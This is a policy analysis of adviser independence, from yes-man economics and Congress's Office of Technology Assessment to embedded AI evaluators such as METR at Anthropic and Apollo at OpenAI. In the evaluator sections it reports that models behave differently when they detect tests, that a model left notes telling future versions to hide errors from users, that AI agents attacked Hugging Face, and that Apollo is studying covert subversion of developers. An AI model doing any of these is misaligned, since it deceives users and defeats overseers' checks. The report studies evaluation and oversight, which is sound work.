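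Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, though they may then have little reason to work hard. But Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can make a worker both work hard and tell the truth. This solution suits a firm that can write detailed contracts. A government can rarely pay the head of a testing institute through such a contract, and it often punishes unwelcome advice informally, for example by not inviting the adviser to the next meeting.

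Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues from a libertarian position that yes men are mainly a problem in government, because a firm that relies on them loses money and may go bankrupt. He is probably right that governments get weaker feedback, although voters and courts give them some. The argument is weaker for firms that develop AI, because a company could misjudge the risk of a rare disaster for years without losing money.

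Burns's quick departure gives CAISI's staff some reason to think about what the White House wants to hear. Nobody has reported that this changed a finding, but if staff were holding back, outsiders would probably see only agreement.

The problem can also start with the decision-maker. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) concludes that information given to a sufficiently biased policymaker will take on the policymaker's bias. Replacing the adviser would do little to help such a policymaker.

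### What changes outside the models

Crawford and Sobel assume that the minister can't check anything. Another group of models, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom, assumes that an adviser can hide evidence but can't falsify it. If the minister knows that the adviser has test results he won't show her, she should suspect that they hurt his case. He then has a reason to show any result better than she would otherwise assume, which can leave only the worst results hidden.

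Evidence that others can check is especially valuable to an adviser whom people distrust. A reader who doubts CAISI's criticism of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 can download the model and repeat the tests, but hardly anyone outside the American AI companies could repeat tests on their unreleased models.

Officials with security clearances can check a classified assessment, but the public has to take the adviser's word for it. An organisation that moves closer to government may therefore become more believable to ministers but less believable to everyone else.

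Both models also describe a single conversation. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly. If both care enough about the future, he can tell her the exact truth, and in return she moves the decision at most halfway towards what he wants. With a bias of 0.2, each loses 0.01 on average under a halfway compromise, whereas in a single meeting she would lose about 0.061 and he would lose about 0.101.

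An FFRDC that has worked with the same sponsor for decades could plausibly reach an understanding like this. CAISI's recent directors could not, because they left too soon. But a long relationship can also make an adviser rely on the sponsor's approval, so the relationship's value depends on whether the adviser can disagree without losing that approval.

Concern for his reputation can make an adviser more or less honest. If people later find out whether he was right, he has a reason to be accurate. But if they judge him by whether he sounds biased, he may misreport even when he agrees with the minister about everything. For example, a neutral tester who finds a company's model safe, but knows that critics suspect her of being too friendly to industry, might call it dangerous so that people will listen to her next report.

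Consulting several advisers can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose the minister consults the worried tester and also a relaxed one, who calls 95% of safe models safe but also 50% of dangerous ones. The two testers agree half the time, and are then right 95% of the time. When they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and she is back to a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. Two neutral testers agree more often, 68% of the time, and are then right about 94% of the time. A balanced pair of biased testers is therefore no better overall than a pair of neutral ones, but she may find it easier to recruit.

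These figures depend on each tester making mistakes independently, which is less likely if the same foundation funds them.

### Shared goals and dependence

In the models, closeness helps when it means shared goals. The smaller the gap between what an adviser and a minister want, the more he can tell her and the more she can believe. But closeness is harmful when it means that he needs her approval to keep his job, funding or access, because an adviser in that position learns to agree with her, whatever his goals are.

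Independence removes the pressure to agree with the minister, but it doesn't bring the adviser's goals closer to hers. If an advocacy group's founder funded it, as ARI's did in 2023, she could be fairly sure that the group meant what it said, but she would still have to take its goals into account.

| The adviser | What the minister can believe |
|---|---|
| Shares her goals and can safely disagree | Detailed advice, including advice she dislikes |
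| Shares her goals but needs her approval | Disagreement, much more than agreement |
| Has other goals and can safely disagree | Broad conclusions, and anything that goes against his known leaning |
| Has other goals and needs her approval | Evidence she can check, and very little else |

For the reason Calvert gave, an adviser who needs the minister's approval is more convincing when he disagrees with her. He leans towards whatever she already thinks, so he will probably contradict her only if his evidence is strong. The danger is that he never contradicts her.

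An adviser who shares most of the decision-maker's goals may still not recommend what he thinks is best. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which projects are best but places less value on doing nothing than she does. Suppose he has found that auditing AI companies' procedures would do more good than another round of hacking tests, but audits look less promising to her. If he recommends audits, she may do nothing, so he recommends the tests, even though both of them would have preferred the audits.

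If officials ignored CAISI because they thought its goals differed from theirs, the plan to move its leaders into the White House might show them otherwise, and they might listen more. But the move would also put the testers under the direct supervision of people who can dismiss them, and nothing in the models suggests that this would make their advice more accurate. Jade Leung's double role in Britain carries less of this risk if UK AISI's other staff can publish findings that the prime minister dislikes.

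An adviser who shares the minister's goals may not share anyone else's. If she wants to please AI companies, an adviser who also wants to please them will tell her a great deal, but the public should believe very little of what he says in her defence. A testing body that publishes verdicts on companies' models has to convince people with many different goals. Congress is even harder to convince, because an expert who is close to one faction is usually far from several others, which gives experts there a reason to stay neutral.

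## Which experts do legislators trust?

A member of Congress who wants technical advice can ask a federal agency, a university, a think tank or a lobbyist, but any of them may have goals she doesn't share. In 1972 Congress tried to avoid this problem by creating its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members of both parties came to regard it as credible, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

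### The Office of Technology Assessment

*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) concludes that the most important reason for creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was Congress's wish for technical advice independent of the executive. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on testimony from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend its money. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) argues that the Johnson administration's misleading statements about the Vietnam War increased Congress's distrust of the executive. Some critics expected OTA to attack industry and nicknamed it the "Office of Technology Harassment".

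The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the office's board as six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. Each party therefore had six votes, so neither could outvote the other. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner.

OTA had limited control over which questions it studied. The chair of a congressional committee could request a study, either personally or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also request one, and its director could start one after consulting the board. Ordinary members had no right to request studies. OTA relied heavily on contractors and outside specialists, and its reports compared options without recommending any. It produced about 750 reports and papers, and its budget reached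 $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995.

Congress therefore controlled OTA's funding, its director's job and most of the questions it studied. OTA could usually publish its findings, although the board could withhold some of them. It was formally less independent than a think tank with a generous donor, but the members of Congress who oversaw it disagreed with each other.

### Does serving rivals make experts neutral?

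Bimber (1996) argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. Experts who advise a president answer only to him. He wants support for his programme and can replace advisers who don't provide it, so he tends to draw them into politics. Experts who serve a legislature answer to many rivals, including two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees. If they slant a finding to please one of them, they anger another that also votes on their budget. Neutrality is therefore their safest strategy, whatever their private opinions.

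*The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) describes how Russell Peterson, an early director of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), drew up his own list of priority subjects. Congress disliked this, and he lasted less than a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, refused to endorse legislative proposals and concentrated on giving committees the information they wanted. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided taking firm positions.

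The most serious accusation of bias concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. After OTA published a critical study of the plan, the conservative Heritage Foundation claimed in 1984 that some OTA staff had put the political goal of discrediting it ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory also questioned whether the study was accurate, but three reviewers chosen by Gibbons commended it.

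Heritage generally praised OTA's quality controls and worried most about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. This roughly fits Bimber's argument, since the trouble came where the bipartisan check was weakest. But an accurate study could have caused the same trouble. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later said it had been clear to OTA that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

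### Why did Congress close it?

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee for Congress's own budget, said that OTA had done a good job but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. Some members wanted to cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and move the rest to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the merger and it never happened. The House had not appointed its members to OTA's board that session.

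Cato Unbound argues that OTA was closed because years of neutrality had left it with few enemies but nobody willing to fight for it. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) instead blames a political grudge and describes OTA as "making bold pronouncements".

Neutrality can't be the whole explanation, because Congress's other advisory agencies were also nonpartisan and survived. These agencies did regular work that members would have missed. The Congressional Research Service answered questions from individual members, the General Accounting Office audited federal spending, and the Congressional Budget Office supplied budget figures. Bimber himself observed that OTA's contribution was less formalised than theirs. A grudge probably mattered to some Republicans, since Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking OTA's missile defence work in 1988. But they would have found it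 much harder to act on the grudge if every member had needed OTA each week.

Cato Unbound also suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. This seems unlikely because Democrats controlled the House from OTA's creation until January 1995. A partisan OTA would probably have leaned their way, giving the new Republican majority a better reason to close it.

The closure doesn't refute Bimber's argument, which is about how experts behave, not whether they survive. But it shows that rival masters protect an expert body only while more than one of them has power. In 1995 one party controlled both chambers, and OTA's supporters in the other party could not save it. CAISI has also had rival masters in the Commerce Department, the security agencies and the White House, but they all work for one president, who can settle their disputes without needing a neutral referee.

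Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. The House voted $6 million to revive the office in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes lingering concerns, particularly among conservatives, about whether the model works and about its political baggage. The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) took over some of the work, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then opened a new science office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

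By law, federal agencies must give OTA information on request, so a revived OTA could ask the Commerce Department for assessments that CAISI has not published. However, the same law forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to rely on others to test AI models.

### Do the two parties trust the same research?

The best recent evidence comes from *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025). The paper covers 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. It matches their references to a database of scientific papers to show who cited what between 1995 and 2021.

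Both parties cited more research over time, but Democrats cited more than Republicans. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite a scientific paper as those from Republican-controlled ones. Committees that switched from Republican to Democratic control cited an average of 196 more papers in the next two-year Congress. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

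The two parties also tended to cite different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers in the study had citations from both parties, while Furnas and colleagues estimated that 12% to 13% would have if party made no difference. Many papers had only one citation, so they could not have been cited by both. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, 31% had citations from both parties, against an expected 59%.

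This is partly because the parties work on different subjects, so Furnas and colleagues also compared documents with nearly identical titles. One pair was about the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply. Both cited just one of the 62 papers that appeared in either document.

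Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. The table shows some differences between Democrats and Republicans in this group.

| Respondents who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
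| Trust them completely to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Rate the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, "very trustworthy" on public policy | 61.2% | 22.8% |
| Rate the American Association for the Advancement of Science "very trustworthy" on public policy | 40.7% | 8.2% |

Most Republicans in the survey still trusted scientists at least partly, and they trusted them more than Republican voters did. An AI organisation can therefore use scientific evidence with both parties, but an endorsement from the National Academies will probably impress Democratic staff much more than Republican staff.

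These figures are limited as evidence about legislators. The survey's results combine congressional staff with many other people, and its questions were about scientists in general, not AI. The committee documents are mostly hearing transcripts and witnesses' statements, so the citations partly reflect whom the majority invited to speak. A citation also doesn't prove that the paper changed anyone's mind, because staff may look for a paper to support a decision the member has already made.

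The study's funders included Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, both progressive organisations. A Republican reader could reasonably take that into account, but the data and code are public, so anyone can check the results.

Furnas and Wang's (2026) follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked at papers that both parties cite. These made up 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas said that the more political a topic is, the more partisan the science seems to be. For example, papers cited by both parties were more common in economics than in work on race or gender.

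Neither study looks at AI separately. If Furnas is right, an AI evaluator's reputation with both parties depends partly on whether AI becomes a party issue, which the evaluator doesn't control. A finding about how well a model can hack a power company might interest members of both parties today, but it could become evidence for one side if the parties later split over whether to regulate AI companies.

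### Congress and AI experts

In June 2023 Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, testified before the House Science Committee (2023). Six months later the committee's leaders had doubts about the kind of research RAND does.

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats from the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST, the standards agency that had just begun to set up the US AI Safety Institute. The letter, announced in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), was about how the institute would fund outside research. The signers did not name the organisations that worried them, and NIST had not said publicly which groups would get grants.

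A news report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified RAND as one of the planned recipients. It relied on two unnamed sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. The policy specialist may have had an interest in the outcome, since technology companies have a stake in who studies their products. RAND did not respond to the reporter's questions about a partnership with NIST. But the letter supports part of the story, because its footnotes criticise a RAND report on AI and biological risks for lacking academic peer review.

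Legislators can reasonably ask about peer review when they can't check the science themselves, and Congress is used to it. In the 2025 study, fewer than 2% of the papers cited by only one party's committees were preprints, meaning papers released before peer review. But researchers often publish work on AI as preprints or on their own websites, because a journal can take longer to review a paper than a company takes to replace the model it studies. A strict peer-review rule would have kept much of the newest evidence out of the institute's work.

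Some of the letter's signers supported the institute. In February 2024 three of them, two Democrats and a Republican, joined a request for an extra $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They were apparently willing to trust a public testing body but wanted to know more about the private groups it might pay. RAND's case also suggests that legislators demand less of a witness than of a grant recipient. Members can question a witness in public and hear from others, while a grant uses public money and may shape research for years.

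Helen Toner's testimony shows how an expert can draw on both past closeness to an AI company and present independence from it. Toner worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and had earlier been on OpenAI's board. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee invited her to a September 2024 hearing on "insiders' perspectives". *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) concentrates on subjects that people inside leading AI companies discuss very differently from people outside. Her time on the board let her speak about this with authority, and senators had more reason to believe her because OpenAI no longer had any say over her position.

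Evaluators have a further advantage if they can demonstrate their results. Apollo Research says its staff visited the United States, where they met government officials, explained the strengths and limits of AI evaluations, and demonstrated some of their findings. An official who watches a model misbehave doesn't need to understand the statistics, but still has to trust that the evaluator hasn't picked an unusual example.

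Both parties have welcomed Horizon's fellows. There are too few fellows to show which party trusts them more, and a free staff member appeals even to an office that doubts the sponsor. Job offers are better evidence of trust, because the office then has to pay the salary. The Washington Examiner reports that many fellows receive full-time offers, including one placed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited Horizon fellows.

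The conflict-of-interest charge in the Examiner's article comes from a watchdog group, not a member of Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight complained that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His wording is a little misleading, since the best documented money came from foundations rather than AI companies. Horizon replied much as it had to earlier critics.

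### Trusted advice that nobody uses

Legislators can trust an expert and still have no use for advice that arrives too late. Slowness was probably the most frequent complaint about OTA, from supporters as well as critics. Its reports went through careful peer review and could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Delays would be a worse problem for AI. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about a month after the model's release. A report that took as long as OTA's usually did would have described a model that few people still used.

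OTA's format suited Congress better than its timetable did. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 2006 that the National Academies usually gather experts to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of their options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, than be told what to do. An AI evaluator could similarly tell a committee what each of three possible testing rules would catch and cost, and leave the choice to the members.

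A list of options is most useful to a committee before its chair has settled on a text. After that, members need help with definitions, amendments and replies to opponents. A fellow in a member's office or a think tank that shares the member's aims can provide all of this. OTA couldn't have drafted one party's bill without losing the other party's confidence. Neutral experts are therefore likely to have the most influence early on, and the sponsor's allies later.

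Members also care about their own districts. Someone who represents a town with a new data centre may want to know how much electricity it will use and how many jobs it will bring, and a general report on AI risk won't help much with that. OTA took requests only from committees and its board, so most members never had a reason to call it. An AI organisation that answers small questions from many offices might build the support that OTA lacked, but it would have less time for the research that makes its answers useful.

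### Legislatures outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence concerns the US Congress, which is an unusual legislature. Its members often vote against their own party's president, and its committees have large staffs and can write their own bills. In Britain, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and writes most of the laws that pass. If Bimber is right, a British expert body would be under little pressure to stay neutral between parties, because the government usually wins. The European Parliament should be a better place to look for neutral experts, since no single party has a majority there and members have to form coalitions.

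Testing these predictions would take data like those Furnas and colleagues collected in the United States. They call for similar studies in other countries. Researchers could record what research British select committees and European Parliament committees cite, and whether rival parties cite the same papers. But citations would miss private briefings, so researchers would also have to ask members and their staff whom they call with questions about AI, and whose answers they have stopped believing.

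## Do evaluators who work inside AI companies stay independent?

In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had published its own investigation of the attack in August. METR's *Featured Research* lists that investigation as a partnership with OpenAI, so what METR could tell senators depended partly on the access OpenAI chose to give.

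AI companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and the US government has left much of the checking to them. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI says it promised independent assessments of its safety controls as its part of the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company with nearly the same access as its staff. These evaluators can see far more than other outsiders, but the company they examine decides whether to let them in.

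### Why test a model before it is finished?

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception and skills such as planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. But a short test of a model leaves a lot unexamined. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's risks without testing the final version and training the model further itself.

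Apollo Research's publications list, *Scheming research*, includes *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*. One reason to assess training as well as the finished model is that models may act differently when they detect a test, which Apollo and OpenAI found, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch story. OpenAI also found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Someone who saw only the finished model might never learn of those notes, or of what in the training had encouraged them.

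Tests just before release also come too late to prevent harm from a model's earlier use inside the company. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. Companies now use their newest models for their own research, sometimes months before release, so an evaluator who waits for the release misses the period when the model has the most access to the company's systems.

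### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details remain off limits. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

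Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Suppose METR concludes that a model hid a mistake from its supervisors, and Anthropic removes a paragraph about the model's design. METR could still publish the conclusion, say that a technical passage is missing and say it thinks the removal was unnecessary.

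METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, so SecureBio has some reason to avoid annoying the company while writing the review.

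The terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic had already promised to bring in outside evaluators and needed a credible one to accept, which probably gave METR more bargaining power than a little-known organisation would have had.

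### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of models from different stages of training.

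Six Apollo researchers will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims, as set out by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not reward this kind of subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

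METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after their main training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings.

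Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but its main readers will still be the people whose work it examines.

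Apollo has more freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions, but its assignment is narrow. Its access covers only the agreed claims, certain models and certain periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it can't withhold or redact anything merely because it makes the company look bad. Apollo will publish two reports, in which it can list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

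The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks her team ignored a warning therefore can't quietly take her concern to Apollo, and she might not take it there at all if she fears for her job.

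Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an evaluator who repeats a mistaken remark as fact. But conversations are most useful when employees mention something missing from the records, which Apollo may have no other way to prove. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

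Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to the messages matters because evaluators who have to request documents must first know what to ask for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

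Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The critics are right on the published terms, because assessors need permission to speak to most staff and few employees face that restriction. The programme may still uncover important problems, because Apollo and METR will see training records that outsiders almost never see.

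The choice of subjects is another limit. As OpenAI describes them, the four assignments cover its models' behaviour and its safeguards, but not how much AI is speeding up its own research, even though it hopes to have built an AI researcher by March 2028. METR had just published an assessment of that subject at Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Such a speed-up could let dangerous capabilities outpace safety measures. METR published its findings on 5 November. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from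 it.

METR used benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, to compare how quickly Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still controlled the research.

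Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own earlier work gives reasons to distrust it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk.

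The benchmark estimate is stronger evidence, but outsiders can't fully reproduce it because they can't test Anthropic's internal models, only the released ones. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The scores also come from Anthropic's own version of a public index.

For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had under the October arrangement. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it says Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions had been made, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German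 republication of METR's text, acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

For example, METR reported no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. This matters for policy because a bottleneck would give governments more time. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see which ones METR considered or how it ruled them out.

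McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder to check METR's work. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. The safety argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the same secrecy, so an outsider can't tell how many redactions the safety argument alone would have justified.

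METR still published findings that Anthropic probably did not want published. After reading both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The company gains nothing from a statement that its public report understated a risk, although investors might welcome news that its models were improving quickly.

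Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood. METR staff can therefore dispute the company's position in public, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and what to do about it.

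Anthropic evidently still trusted METR after its criticism in May, since it gave METR the highest tier of access five months later. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable review and still be given access. However, Anthropic was by then under public pressure to accept scrutiny, and METR is better known than most evaluators. Nobody has reported a much harder test of the arrangement, in which an embedded evaluator's findings threatened to stop a major release.

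### Who pays the evaluators?

METR is funded by donations, does not accept payment for assessing the risks of companies' models, and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the previous six months. That is about seven times CAISI's regular annual budget, although donors may pay the money over several years. No AI company could bankrupt METR by refusing to renew a contract, which a client could do to a small consultancy.

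Companies give METR access to their models, along with free tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge for using a model. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Losing them would hurt METR, but losing access would hurt it far more, because its evaluations depend heavily on developers' permission. All the evaluations on METR's list were partnerships with the developer except three, which tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and had no company involvement.

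METR's donors could also shape its agenda. They would probably push it towards finding danger, while a host company would usually prefer reassuring results. These pressures partly offset each other, but readers should know about both.

### How does this compare with a place in government?

The table compares two embedded evaluators with CAISI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
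| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The administration, which appoints CAISI's leaders |
| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Records on four claims, and approved employees | Models that developers supply, and classified information |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute | Apollo, subject to redactions and rules on what employees tell it | Officials, who told it in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments |
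| How could the access end? | Anthropic could withdraw it | The pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI need not renew it | Developers could withdraw models, or officials could change CAISI's job |

Evaluators who work inside an AI company or close to government get information that outsiders lack, but they depend on a host that could shut them out. The host can also use their presence to reassure the public. People could mistake METR's presence at Anthropic for a safety certificate, as Reich feared they would with CAISI's tests.

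A company has less power over an embedded evaluator's organisation than the White House has over CAISI. Anthropic can't dismiss METR's president or cut its main funding, and if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public. METR currently has more freedom to publish when working inside a private company than CAISI has inside the government.

But a government answers to more people than a company does. Congress can question METR and Anthropic as well as CAISI, but it did not write the agreement between METR and Anthropic and can't easily change it. The government can also use its legal powers to act on a finding of danger, as it did when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models. METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, customers or officials respond.

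Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. A bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't ask them to leave, and they belong to an agency that can order the bank to change. METR has none of these protections. But METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas bank inspectors' reports are normally confidential.

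Companies' power to choose their evaluators is probably the largest remaining threat to independence. Reuters reports that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that wants a place at the next company, or a higher tier at this one, may soften a judgement without being asked, much like Prendergast's yes men. METR can resist this better than most because it has its own money and an established reputation. A smaller evaluator competing for its first place inside a company would find it harder. If a government or an independent body assigned evaluators, companies would have less opportunity to reward lenient ones.

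## Which arrangements have changed AI policy?

Organisations that work on AI policy often tell donors that they have influenced particular laws. Some of these claims are true, but officials hear from many people before they write a rule, and each organisation knows mainly about its own meetings. Comparing organisations close to government with independent ones therefore requires a stricter standard for policy uptake, which here means a traceable effect on a law, rule, official decision or government practice.

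### How to test a claim of influence

A convincing claim passes three checks:

1. A path connects the work to a text or a decision. A draft, an email, an unusual number that reappears or an official's own account can show one. A meeting on its own can't.
2. The work plausibly made a difference. If officials had already decided, or several other groups were proposing the same thing, the organisation may have added little.
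3. The result outlasted a change of government.

If a policy survives, that doesn't prove an organisation influenced it, but it shows how much any influence mattered. An organisation can write half of an executive order that the next president cancels.

An organisation's own account can overstate or understate its influence on policy. A think tank that wants its grant renewed may present a polite email from an official as a policy success, but if its role becomes controversial, it has a reason to play it down. Opponents of a policy may also exaggerate the think tank's part, because a rule looks worse if unelected experts with wealthy donors wrote it.

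Lists of successes mislead even when every item is true. If governments adopted four of one group's 40 proposals and two of another's five, a list would make the first group look better, although its success rate was 10% and the other's was 40%. Such lists also leave out well-placed organisations that nobody listened to. CAISI was part of the department that restricted Anthropic's models in 2026, but its findings seem to have had little influence.

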